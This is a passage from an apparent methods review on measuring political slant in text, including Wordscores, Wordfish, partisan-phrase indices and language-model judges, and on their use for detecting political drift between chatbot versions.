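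The index still captured real differences between newspapers, since noise alone would not correlate with readers' politics. The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant, while its owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, newspapers in Republican areas may cover different subjects as well as describe the same subjects differently, and the index combines the two.

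### Choosing the phrases

Simpler ways of choosing phrases can pick very poor ones. In the table below, each party uses 100,000 phrases in total. The counts for "death tax" are real counts from 2005, and the other two rows are invented.

| Phrase | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Difference | Log-odds ratio | z-score | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very common phrase | 5,200 | 4,800 | 400 | 0.08 | 4.2 | 17 |
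| "death tax" | 365 | 35 | 330 | 2.33 | 13.3 | 273 |
| A very rare phrase | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.9 | 8 |

The raw difference ranks the common phrase first, even though the parties use it at nearly the same rate. The log-odds ratio compares the rates in proportion to each other and ranks the rare phrase first, but eight uses could easily come from one speech. Only the measures in the last two columns rank "death tax" first.

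Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found both errors in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference between the parties' rates of use, "to" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Ranking by the log-odds ratio instead gave prominence to obscure words such as "bankruptcy", which is not central to the abortion debate. It came up because a Democratic senator wanted to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines.

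Their solution takes the log-odds ratio and divides it by its standard error. For a word that Republicans use R times out of n(R), and Democrats D times out of n(D), the log-odds ratio is

δ = log[(R + α) / (n(R) + A − R − α)] − log[(D + α) / (n(D) + A − D − α)],

and the z-score is approximately

z = δ / √[1/(R + α) + 1/(D + α)].

Here α is the number of imaginary uses of the word that the researcher adds to each party's count as a prior, and A is the sum of α over all words. The table uses an α of 0.5 for every phrase, which avoids dividing by zero. The rare phrase then gets a low z-score because its standard error is large.

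With the z-scores, the lists for the abortion debate made much more sense. Republicans talked about babies and the details of the medical procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. But words such as "the" and "not" still ranked too high, so Monroe and colleagues recommend a larger prior that reflects how common each word usually is. Common words then need stronger evidence to count as partisan. Suppose the prior is worth 50,000 phrases for each party, and the common phrase in the table makes up 5 percent of them. The prior then adds 2,500 uses to each party's count, which reduces the phrase's z-score from 4.2 to 3.4.

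They prefer this to deleting common words from a standard list, which would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. They also found that chi-squared selects nearly the same words as the z-score, but chi-squared doesn't show which party uses a word more.

The same calculation can compare two versions of a chatbot instead of two parties. The words with the highest z-scores are the ones whose use changed most clearly. If "key takeaways" ranks far above any political phrase, style has changed, and the researcher should be careful with any slant score from the same answers.

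### When identical speakers look different

A measure of how far two groups differ in their language faces another problem, which Gentzkow and Shapiro later studied with Matt Taddy. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, define partisanship as how well a single phrase reveals a speaker's party. An observer starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. After hearing one phrase, the observer's probability that the speaker is a Republican becomes

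ρ = q(R) / [q(R) + q(D)],

where q(R) and q(D) are the rates at which the two parties use the phrase. This is the same calculation that Wordscores uses to decide which reference text a word came from. Partisanship is the probability that the observer gives to the speaker's true party, averaged over phrases and parties:

π = ½ Σ q(R) × ρ + ½ Σ q(D) × (1 − ρ).

π is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. In the earlier example with "border" and "wage", where each side used its own word three times as often as the other side's, π is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

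Putting the observed rates directly into the formula for π can give a badly wrong estimate when there are many possible phrases and not much text. Suppose two versions of a chatbot are identical, and each draws 100 phrases at random from the same 10,000. On average they will share only 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 phrase. Nearly every phrase drawn will appear in only one version's sample, so the formula will give about 0.995 when the true answer is 0.5.

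More text reduces the error slowly. With 10,000 phrases from each version, the formula still gives about 0.72, and with 100,000 it gives about 0.525. In a study over time, if a researcher collects 100,000 phrases per version for one comparison and only 10,000 for the next, the chatbot will seem to have changed much more the second time, even if it never changed.

Gentzkow and colleagues analyzed congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016, with about 508,000 different phrases. To test the simple estimate, they assigned speakers to parties at random, which made the true value of π 0.5 in every period. The estimate was far above 0.5, and it rose and fell over time much like the estimate for the real parties. A chatbot researcher can do the same check by shuffling the version labels on the answers.

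They corrected the error in two ways. In the first, called a leave-out estimate, they judged each speaker's phrases using probabilities calculated only from other speakers. In the chatbot example, a second batch of 100 phrases from the new version would share about one phrase with the first batch from each version, so it would not look closer to either. In the second, which they prefer, they fitted a statistical model with a penalty that sets the party difference for a phrase to zero unless the evidence for it is strong. This model also adjusts for things like the speaker's state and gender. Both methods gave values close to 0.5 when parties were assigned to speakers at random.

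The simple estimate implied that speech in Congress was more partisan in the past than it is now, but the corrected estimate reverses that trend. On the corrected estimate, an observer who heard a one-minute speech in 1873–75 would, on average, have assigned a 54 percent probability to the speaker's true party. That probability was still only 57 percent in 1989–90, but it reached 73 percent by 2007–09. Most of this increase came from the parties using different language about the same topics rather than choosing different topics.

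*Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the Senate from 1981 to 2017, using a model that doesn't use speakers' party labels. The model extends the method in *Text-based ideal points* by letting each topic's vocabulary change over time. An earlier version of the study, *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022), applied the model to 614,613 speeches. The gap between the parties was negligible before the 1990s, then grew rapidly and peaked around 2010.

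This makes it less likely that the recent rise is a product of one statistical method, although both studies use the same collection of speeches. The low values for the 1980s are harder to interpret because the model estimates the main difference in how senators discuss each topic, and in those years that difference may have had little to do with party.

### What a phrase reveals about stance

Even a perfect measure of partisan language would not measure stance. In 2005, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say that President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system, would create "personal accounts", and never to call them "private accounts". Gentzkow and Shapiro found that "personal accounts" was among the most Republican phrases in Congress and "private accounts" among the most Democratic. A candidate who followed Luntz's advice would have moved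 right on their index while supporting the same plan.

Votes in Congress provide a more general test. Gentzkow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how Republican a member's speech was and how conservatively the member voted. But much of that correlation reflects the difference between the parties, and it fell to 0.13 after they controlled for party. Phrases are much better at separating Democrats from Republicans than at showing which members of a party are further left or right. Two versions of a chatbot are likely to differ less than the two parties do, so the smaller correlation is probably the better guide to how well phrases can distinguish them.

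The earlier version of the study by Hofmarcher and colleagues reports a more encouraging correlation of 0.77 between the gap in the parties' speech and the gap in their votes. This correlation is across whole sessions of Congress, not individual members, and both gaps grew over the period, which would make them correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Over the longer period that Gentzkow and colleagues studied, the two gaps had very different trends.

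The link is weak partly because each party talks more about the issues on which voters trust it, a tendency called issue ownership. In the 2005 speeches, "minimum wage", "oil companies" and "credit card" were Democratic phrases, while "stem cell", "natural gas" and "border security" were Republican ones. None of these phrases shows which side of the issue the speaker is on. Some Democratic phrases were names for the other party, including "Republican party" and "Senate Republicans", so a chatbot that received more questions about the Republican Party would seem to move toward the Democrats.

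Issue ownership can also distort scores for individual speakers. The earlier Hofmarcher study ranked Senator Byron Dorgan as the most liberal Democrat, although his votes put him in the middle of his party. The study attributes this to his leadership of the Senate's energy panel and his early support for renewable energy. *A Structural Text-Based Scaling Model for Analyzing Political Discourse* (2024) reports that a senator's gender significantly affected the estimated position on abortion, and that women spoke more about women's health.

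A single phrase can determine the result. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average in Gentzkow and Shapiro's data, largely because it often printed "African American", and they excluded it. Rozado, who counted partisan phrases in text from AI models, suggests that Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday language. If so, a chatbot that started to write more plainly could appear to move left.

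Quotation causes a different kind of error. An even-handed answer about the estate tax might mention that opponents call it the "death tax", and the index would count this as Republican language. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven phrases and found that 10 percent of their appearances in newspapers were inside quotation marks. For "death tax" the figure was 36 percent. Chatbots often describe both sides of an argument, so a new version's slant score could change just because it describes them more thoroughly.

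Negation is worse, because preparing the text can delete it. When Gentzkow and Shapiro removed common words from their data, "war on terror" and "war against terror" became the same phrase. That merger is harmless, but "voted for tax relief" and "voted against tax relief" would also both become "vote tax relief", even though they express opposite stances.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two names for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax." When Republicans used either name in 2005, they chose "death tax" 89 percent of the time, while Democrats chose it 15 percent of the time. The share was about 43 percent in the Washington Times and about 7 percent in the Washington Post. These shares don't depend on how often anyone discusses the tax, so more questions about it would not by themselves change a chatbot's share. A change would indicate different framing,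 but researchers would still have to read the answers to exclude quotations and find out whether the chatbot supported the tax.

### Phrase lists that age

Parties also change which phrases they use, and sometimes a phrase that was more common in one party becomes more common in the other. The table shows Gentzkow and colleagues' estimates of how often each party used two phrases, per 100,000 phrases.

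| Phrase | Congress | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human rights" | 1967–68 | 7 | 44 |
| "human rights" | 1987–88 | 101 | 78 |
| "American people" | 2007–08 | 230 | 278 |
| "American people" | 2015–16 | 327 | 205 |

The partisan lean of "minimum wage" also reversed. Republicans used it about twice as often as Democrats in 1987–88, but by 2005 it was among the most Democratic phrases in Congress. Other phrases, such as "immigration reform" and "job creator", were partisan only while Congress was debating a particular issue. A chatbot that always used "American people" at the same rate would look slightly Democratic when scored with a phrase list from 2007–08 and clearly Republican with one from 2015–16.

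What people discuss within a topic also changes. In the earlier study by Hofmarcher and colleagues, the most common phrase in one environmental topic was "nuclear waste" at the start of the 1980s and "climate change" by 2015–16. An old list can miss much of what people now say about a subject, even if its phrases are all still associated with the same parties.

For this reason, some researchers build new lists. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, measured the slant of Reddit comments from before and after the release of ChatGPT. To capture current political language, they took their phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record instead of the 2005 Record used in earlier studies. They used the same list for both periods, so a change in the list could not have produced the shift they found.

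## Tests of these methods on party manifestos and speeches

Researchers can test scaling methods on party manifestos because they have other ways to measure parties' positions. In an expert survey, political scientists place each party on a numbered scale. In hand coding, trained readers assign each sentence of a manifesto to a policy category. The largest collection of hand-coded manifestos, the Manifesto Project, goes back to 1945. Both sources contain errors, but a method is probably wrong if its results conflict with both.

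Most of these tests check whether a method places different parties correctly at a single election. A drift study needs a method that can track one author over time, and far fewer tests have checked for that.

### The first test of Wordscores

Laver, Benoit and Garry tested Wordscores in the paper that introduced it. Britain in the 1990s was a good case because the Labour Party had moved to the center under Tony Blair, past the Liberal Democrats. Laver and colleagues used the three main parties' 1992 manifestos as reference texts and took their positions from a survey of 34 experts. They then scored the 1997 manifestos and compared the results with a new survey of 117 experts. The economic scale runs from more public services at the low end to lower taxes at the high end.

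| Party | Experts, 1992 | Wordscores, 1997 | Experts, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.35 | 9.17 | 10.30 |
| Liberal Democrats | 8.21 | 5.00 | 5.77 |
| Conservatives | 17.21 | 17.18 | 15.05 |

Using only word counts and the 1992 positions, Wordscores showed that Labour and the Liberal Democrats had changed places. It did not detect the Conservatives' move toward the center, which the experts estimated at about two points.

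The researchers repeated the test in Ireland and on a second scale, which runs from liberal to conservative views on matters such as abortion. They also compared Wordscores with hand coding and with a computer dictionary, a list of words that a researcher assigned to policy positions in advance. The table shows each method's average distance from the experts' scores. All scores are standardized so that one unit is one standard deviation among the parties.

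| Test | Wordscores | Hand coding | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, economic policy | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Ireland, economic policy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Britain, social policy | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ireland, social policy | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Wordscores did best on social policy. For example, it correctly placed Ireland's Progressive Democrats, who favored free markets and liberal social policies, on the liberal side of the social scale. The other two methods put them on the conservative side.

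Wordscores did worst on Irish economic policy, probably because the reference texts were short. The 1992 Irish manifestos contained 4,279 different words, and the 1997 manifestos added 4,188 that Wordscores could not score. The 1997 manifesto of the Democratic Left, a small party, had only 2,549 words. Its estimated position was 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0 to 7.6.

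These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. Three parties have only six possible orders, so random guessing would produce the right order for Britain one time in six. When Bruinsma and Gemenis repeated the analysis, they found that adding or removing target manifestos could change how well Wordscores agreed with the experts, because the original rescaling formula stretches each score according to the others in the set. Standardizing the scores also removes any movement that all the parties share. If every party had moved two points to the right and Wordscores had missed the shift, the distances in the table would be the same.

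Laver and colleagues also scored German manifestos without knowing German. They used 1990 manifestos from four parties as reference texts, and the texts they scored included manifestos from the former East German Communists, who were not among the four. Wordscores placed the former Communists at about 4 on the economic scale in both 1990 and 1994, well to the left of the Greens at 7.47. No expert survey was available for comparison, so this test relies on face validity.

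The last test used the Irish confidence debate of 1991, with the prime minister's speech set at +1 and two opposition leaders' speeches at −1. The parties' scores were in a sensible order but very close together. Ministers from the governing party, Fianna Fáil, averaged −0.26 and members of the opposition Labour Party averaged −0.36, although the reference speeches were two points apart. The gap between Fianna Fáil's ordinary members and those of the main opposition party, Fine Gael, was 0.06, less than the standard deviation among the Fianna Fáil members. Wordscores separated the two groups on average, but many individual speeches would have been hard to assign to a side.

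### A larger test in 23 countries

Bruinsma and Gemenis ran a much larger test, covering 117 parties in 23 countries. They used the parties' manifestos for the 2004 European Parliament elections as reference texts and those for 2009 as targets. They estimated positions on four scales: general left–right, economic policy, social and cultural policy, and European integration.

They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation multiplied by a penalty for systematic differences between the two measures. A method that halved every party's distance from the center would have a perfect ordinary correlation with the true positions but a lower concordance. This matters for drift because the method would also halve any change over time.

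On the left–right scale, the concordance between Wordscores and other measures ranged from about 0.2 to 0.55, depending on the source of the reference positions. The other measures, an expert survey and two sets of judgments by people who had read the manifestos or similar documents, agreed with one another at 0.75 to 0.87. Ordinary correlations were also lower for Wordscores than among the other measures, so the penalty built into the concordance measure was not the main cause of the poor result. Across the four scales, Wordscores shared about 5 to 25 percent of variance with the other measures, compared with about 50 percent among the other measures themselves.

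A second test used the estimated positions to predict which of seven European Parliament groups each party joined, if any. The table gives two measures of how well this worked. The pseudo-R² shows how much the positions improve on a model that uses only the size of each group. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the predicted and actual groups, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

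| Source of the positions | Pseudo-R² | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Wordscores (six versions) | 0.07 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.20 |
| Manifesto coders' overall judgments | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| EU Profiler, a voting-advice project | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Chapel Hill expert survey | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The experts may have known which group each party belonged to, which would have given them an unfair advantage. But students who gave a quick overall judgment after reading a manifesto also did far better than Wordscores.

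Better documents may improve Wordscores' results, but they don't guarantee good ones. Bruinsma and Gemenis acknowledge that the collection includes small pamphlets and texts with irrelevant sections, which they kept because researchers usually work with such collections as they find them. They also report that Bräuninger, Debus and Müller (2013) used national manifestos from 13 West European countries and found good agreement with the Manifesto Project in only some of them.

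Restricting the analysis to one topic doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bruinsma and Gemenis scored only the relevant sections of the British manifestos. The economic estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those for the full texts, and the social and cultural estimates improved slightly. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* compared Wordscores, Wordfish and keyword counts with manual coding and expert surveys, using 283 manifestos from eight countries between 1993 and 2013. Ruedin (2017) argued in *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* that automated methods save time on questions such as parties' positions on immigration but can often give misleading results.

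### Wordfish and the length of the texts

Wordfish needs no reference positions, so it would be convenient for measuring chatbot outputs if it worked on short texts. *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) compared it with Wordscores on 254 manifestos from 33 elections in Denmark and Germany. The German manifestos averaged 10,306 words and the Danish ones 1,232.

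The researchers checked both methods against expert placements, the Manifesto Project's hand coding, and the average left–right position that each party's voters gave themselves. They used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the parties, and averaged them across elections.

| Compared with | Wordscores, Denmark | Wordfish, Denmark | Wordscores, Germany | Wordfish, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
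| Experts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Voters | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hand coding | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Wordfish nearly matched Wordscores in Germany but failed in Denmark. To find out why, Hjorth and colleagues shortened the German manifestos to about the length of the Danish ones by randomly sampling their words. This removed roughly half of the gap between Wordfish's performance in Germany and in Denmark. They attribute the other half to the more ideological vocabulary of German parties.

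Chatbot answers have both features that caused trouble in Denmark. They are short, and companies often train chatbots to avoid partisan language. Pooling answers makes the text longer but doesn't make the vocabulary more political.

The Danish result also makes Wordfish look slightly better than it should, because the researchers chose the direction of its scale that gave the higher average correlation. This is reasonable when experts have already placed the parties, but nobody has a similar list of correct positions for successive versions of a chatbot.

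Wordscores did much better here than in the 23-country test. Bruinsma and Gemenis argue that rank correlations are too lenient for a method meant to measure distances as well as order. This probably explains part of the difference, though their ordinary correlations were also low. National manifestos may contain clearer information about left and right than manifestos for European elections.

Rank correlations within each election are also a limited test of whether a method measures drift. If every party moved one point to the right between two elections, their order would stay the same and so would the correlation, whether or not the method detected the move. Wordscores could reach a correlation of 0.8 at every Danish election without measuring any party's movement correctly.

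### Can Wordscores follow a party over time?

Budge and Pennings (2007), in *Do they work?*, directly tested how well Wordscores tracks party movement by comparing it with the Manifesto Project's hand-coded series for parties in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that Wordscores tended to "flatten out party movement". Using expert scores instead, for British manifestos from 1979 to 1997, did not improve the results.

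According to Bruinsma and Gemenis, Benoit and Laver (2007) replied in *Benchmarks for text analysis* that Budge and Pennings had merged several manifestos before using them as reference texts, and that the Manifesto Project's estimates were too controversial to serve as a benchmark.

A small example gives some support to the objection about merging. Suppose a right-wing party uses "border" 30 times and "wage" 10 times per 1,000 words at two elections. A left-wing party uses them 10 and 30 times at the first election, then 20 times each at the second. If the reference texts are the first election's manifestos, with the left-wing one set at −1 and the right-wing one at +1, "border" scores +0.5 and "wage" scores −0.5. Based on these two words alone, the left-wing party's score moves from −0.25 to 0.

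If the researcher merges each party's two manifestos, the left-wing reference averages 15 uses of "border" and 25 of "wage". "Border" then scores +0.33 and "wage" scores −0.43. The left-wing party's move shrinks from 0.25 to 0.19 because merging averages out part of the change the researcher wanted to measure.

But the loss in this example is only about a quarter, so merging may not explain a nearly flat series. Budge and Pennings merged because they wanted one authoritative reference for the whole period, and comparing elections in pairs had its own reliability problems. If each comparison uses new references, the scale can change from one election to the next.

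The objection that the hand-coded benchmark is itself unreliable is harder to judge. Hand coders make mistakes, so some of the jumps in their series may be errors rather than real movement, and the flatter Wordscores series could be closer to the truth. But defenders of Wordscores would need other evidence of how far the parties moved, and expert surveys don't go back far enough to cover most of the period.

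*Estimating policy positions using political texts* (2007) reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that Wordscores' estimates for Danish manifestos and government speeches from 1945 to 2005 were largely similar to independent measures. Researchers have often cited it as a successful validation, but Bruinsma and Gemenis disagree because, in the paper's own results, Wordscores agreed less well with expert surveys than the Manifesto Project's estimates did. They argue that if the Manifesto Project is too inaccurate to serve as a benchmark, Wordscores must be worse.

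Nobody doubts that Labour moved between 1992 and 1997, but its move may not be better evidence. In the raw scores reported earlier, all three parties moved toward 10.26, the average position of the reference texts.

Some of this movement would have appeared even if no party had changed its policies. Words that appear only in the 1992 Labour manifesto get that manifesto's position as their score, so they pull its own score to the left. The 1997 manifesto lacks many of these words, so it scores closer to the middle. The comparison between Labour and the Liberal Democrats in 1997 doesn't have this problem, because neither manifesto was a reference text.

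The same error could easily occur in a study of chatbots. If a researcher used an old version's answers as a reference text to score the new version's answers, the new version would tend to look more moderate. Both versions should be target texts, scored against references from another source.

These studies cannot establish how accurately Wordscores measures movement because nobody knew how far the parties had actually moved, which is also why there is disagreement over the benchmark. Researchers can check the order of parties against several sources that mostly agree, but the size of a party's move between two elections is much less certain.

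### Speeches, and how uncertain an estimate is

Chatbot answers probably resemble speeches more than manifestos, because a speech responds to whatever is under debate, while a manifesto covers all of a party's policies. Records of speeches also span long periods, which makes them useful for studying change.

*Measuring Polarization with Text Analysis* (Goet, 2019) compares two kinds of method for measuring polarization, meaning how far apart the parties are. It uses 6.2 million records of speeches in the UK House of Commons from 1811 to 2015. Unsupervised methods, such as Wordfish, identify the main pattern in the words without any information about the speakers. Supervised methods also use known facts, in this case each speaker's party.

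Goet concluded that measuring polarization from speeches requires supervised methods. Unsupervised methods depend on the text varying mainly along the dimension the researcher wants to measure, and he found that it often doesn't. His conclusion fits the evidence from the Irish parliament, where legislators' speeches differed mainly between government and opposition rather than between left and right.

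Party labels don't completely solve the problem. In one supervised approach, researchers train a program to predict a speaker's party from the words of a speech, and take high accuracy as a sign of polarization. But the program can use any difference between the parties' speeches, including differences unrelated to ideology. If ministers answer questions and opposition members ask them, the program can learn to tell answers from questions.

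To measure political drift in a chatbot, a program should learn from texts whose political sides are known. If it learned from chatbot outputs with the obvious labels, "old version" and "new version", it could probably tell them apart very well from style alone, so its accuracy would not be evidence of a political difference.

Lowe and Benoit (2013), in *Validating Estimates of Latent Traits from Textual Data Using Human Judgment*, compared Wordfish's estimates of speakers' positions in an Irish budget debate with systematic human judgments of the same speeches. They accepted that the model's assumptions about language are unrealistic and asked whether its results were still valid enough to use. They also examined the model's uncertainty estimates.

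The uncertainty that Wordfish reports needs checking because the method treats each use of a word as separate evidence. A speaker who mentions pensions once in a budget speech will probably mention them several more times, and the later mentions add little information about the speaker's position.

Wordscores makes a similar assumption, which can make its standard errors much too small. In the earlier example with "border" and "wage", a chatbot moved by 0.25, about 2.4 times the standard error calculated from 40 scored words in each version's answers. Suppose those words always came in runs of four, so that an answer that mentioned the border did so four times. Each version's 40 words would then provide only 10 independent pieces of evidence, and the correct standard error would be twice as large. The move would be only 1.2 times that standard error, well within the range of chance.

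Comparing the model with human readers can reveal this kind of overconfidence. If Wordfish clearly separates two speakers but careful readers can't agree on which is further left, its margins of error are probably too small. The comparison needs several readers because readers also make mistakes.

### How much the researcher's choices matter

Using these methods requires many choices, such as which rare words to delete and how many topics to assume. *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable* (Parschan, 2026) tested how much such choices affect the results by running 17 scaling methods on manifestos, parliamentary speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States.

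Six of the methods, including Wordscores and Wordfish, mainly use word frequencies. Three use topic models, three represent words by how they occur together, and five use language models. Parschan attempted 5,537 runs with different settings, of which 4,565 succeeded and produced about 4.25 million position estimates.

To summarize the results, he first adjusted for the country, the type of text, the party and other features of each test. He then calculated an intraclass correlation, or ICC, for each method:

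ICC = variance between settings / (variance between settings + remaining variance).

The variance between settings covers only shifts that move all the parties in the same direction. The ICC is the share of the remaining variation that the choice of settings explains through such shifts, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Thirteen of the 17 methods had an ICC below 0.10, and for seven of them, including Wordscores and Wordfish, it was essentially zero.

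However, the ICC misses some of the most serious changes. Suppose one setting places the German Greens at −1 and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) at +1. If a second setting places them at −0.5 and +1.5, both parties have moved right by 0.5, and the ICC reflects this shift. If a third setting places the Greens at +1 and the AfD at −1, the scale has reversed, but the average of the two parties is still 0, so the ICC doesn't count the reversal as an effect of the setting. Parschan says that a low ICC does not rule out such rearrangements.

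The kind of error the ICC covers matters less for measuring drift, because a shift that affects every text equally cancels out if the researcher uses one setting throughout. A setting that moves some texts left and others right matters more, because it can create a false difference or hide a real one.

The ICC of zero for Wordfish also follows largely from its requirement that the positions in each run average 0, so the parties can shift together very little. The zero for Wordscores is uncertain because a few settings gave extremely unstable estimates, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.74.

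Parschan checked separately for reversed scales by looking at whether each run put the Greens to the left of the AfD, or the Democrats to the left of the Republicans. The table shows the results for some of the methods.

| Method | ICC | Share of runs with left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | 0.00 | 19.1% |
| Wordscores | 0.00 | 24.2% |
| Wordshoal | 0.00 | 52.2% |
| Latent Semantic Scaling | 0.19 | 50.5% |
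| Semantic Scaling | 0.28 | 48.7% |
| Text-based ideal points | 0.34 | 54.2% |
| Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought | 0.81 | 12.5% |

Methods such as Wordfish and Wordshoal can produce a scale with left and right reversed. This is harmless if the researcher checks the order of two parties whose relative positions are known and flips the scale when needed. But someone who ran Wordfish separately on each month of a chatbot's answers and forgot this step could chart large swings between left and right that never happened.

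The reversals for Wordscores are more worrying. The positions of its reference texts fix which end of the scale is left and which is right, so if a run puts the Greens to the right of the AfD, the ordering is probably wrong.

Correcting the reversals left the seven lowest ICCs at or very near zero but changed some of the others considerably. The highest, for Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought, which has a language model compare texts in pairs, fell from 0.81 to 0.36. The original figure was already unreliable because it came from only four combinations of settings.

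Where the ICC was not negligible, one or two choices were usually responsible. The most important were the method's language model, the number of topics, and the seed words, which the researcher supplies to define the two ends of the scale. Latent Semantic Scaling scores every other word by how closely it is associated with the seed words at either end.

Parschan gives a striking example of what seed words can do. He applied Latent Semantic Scaling to the same German manifestos with five different sets:

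- With only the German words for "left" and "right", the AfD came out on the far right and the Social Democrats on the far left.
- With words chosen by the method from *Fightin' Words*, the AfD moved to the far left.
- With words taken from Wordfish results, the AfD was on the extreme right again.
- With either of two other political dictionaries, nearly all the parties were close to the center.

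The manifestos were identical each time. Changing the seed words also changed whether the software automatically added more, so the differences reflect both choices. Researchers who updated the seed words between two measurements could still report that an unchanged chatbot had moved from one end of the political spectrum to the other.

Seed words define what the scale measures, so a researcher who replaces words about taxes with words about immigration should expect different positions. Sensitivity to seed words is therefore not always a fault, but the example shows that researchers can't treat all plausible lists as equivalent.

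The figures describe only the settings that Parschan happened to run, and some methods had far fewer runs than others because they were slow. He later found that the software had originally ignored settings whose names it didn't recognize, so the actual runs could differ from the planned ones without warning. Drift studies that run thousands of prompts through similar software could have the same problem.

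### Why a stable estimate can still be wrong

Parschan warns that a low ICC does not make a method valid, and the earlier tests show why. Wordfish gave nearly identical maps of the German parties when the threshold for deleting rare words was changed. But Hjorth and colleagues found that its order of the Danish parties was almost unrelated to the order given by experts or voters. Changing the threshold tests whether Wordfish keeps finding the same pattern in the words, not whether that pattern is the left-right divide.

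Bruinsma and Gemenis found something similar with Wordscores. Removing the 20 most frequent words instead of a standard list of common words gave nearly identical results, and the estimates still agreed poorly with every other measure of the parties' positions.

A chatbot's style could produce the same combination. A method that wrongly scores hedging as moderation will probably do so under almost any setting, and more consistently as the researcher collects more answers.

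## Language models as readers that score political text

Word counts don't record what a text says about its subject, and more careful counting does not fix the errors this causes. So political scientists have begun to ask a language model, called a judge model, to rate a text's political position. A judge model uses word order and context, and it can score a single sentence. But when the text comes from a chatbot, one language model is rating another, and the judge can change between two measurements just as the chatbot can.

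### Asking and averaging

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked several models to place texts between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if a text had no political content. For a manifesto, they asked about each sentence and averaged the numbers. They ran four tests:

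| Texts | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of the US Congress | Ratings by 597 online participants |
| 98 US senators, with 100 tweets each | Senators' roll-call votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Sentence ratings by political scientists |
| 36 European Parliament speeches in 10 languages | Crowd ratings of translations |

The best models' scores correlated with these kinds of benchmark at above 0.90. The individual tweets appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. On those tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. Scoring them with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

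Le Mens and Gallego found that the best judge models did better than programs trained on about a million tweets from Congress, especially on the small differences within each party, which partisan phrases capture poorly. This within-party result is the most useful one for measuring drift.

An average over sentences can still mix a text's stance with how evenly it covers both sides. Suppose a chatbot's answer on the minimum wage has two sentences of arguments for an increase, scored 20 each, two sentences of arguments against it, scored 80 each, and a conclusion in favor, scored 20. The average is 44. If the next version leaves out the opposing arguments, the average falls to 20, and the chatbot seems to have moved far to the left even though it supports the same policy.

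Scoring the whole answer at once may avoid this. Le Mens and Gallego found that it worked worse than averaging for manifestos, but about equally well for a senator's collected tweets. Most chatbot answers are much shorter than a manifesto.

### Summarizing before scoring

Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, who helped invent Wordscores, have also begun using language models. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) argue that word counts don't capture how strongly a text supports a position. They compare two statements that favor workers. In one, Karl Marx likens capital to a vampire, and in the other, the British Liberal Democrats promise to review the living wage. Any human reader can see that Marx is much further left.

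The researchers had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each read a manifesto in its original language and write an English summary of 300 to 400 words on one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, using a written description of every point on the scale, for a total of nine scores. The researchers repeated the scoring with three worked examples in the prompt and averaged all 18 scores.

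Benoit and colleagues applied this method to 235 manifestos in 21 languages, on six issues. The correlations with expert surveys were mostly between 0.87 and 0.92. They estimated how high such a correlation could reasonably be by repeatedly splitting the experts in an earlier survey into two random groups. The two groups' average placements typically correlated at about 0.90, so on most issues the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

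Decentralization was the exception, with a lower correlation. Almost all parties favor it in their manifestos, but the experts thought that parties differed widely. Hand-coded data also showed almost no opposition in the manifestos, which suggests that the models had scored the texts correctly and the experts were drawing on knowledge from outside them.

Leaving out the summaries made the results substantially worse. With chatbot answers, a summary might also remove greetings, headings and other stylistic features before the judge assigns a score. But a summary can also add positions that the text doesn't contain. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often wrote only that the issue was missing. If a new version of a chatbot stopped taking a position on abortion, a summary that supplied one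 would hide the change.

### Checking texts against stated opinions

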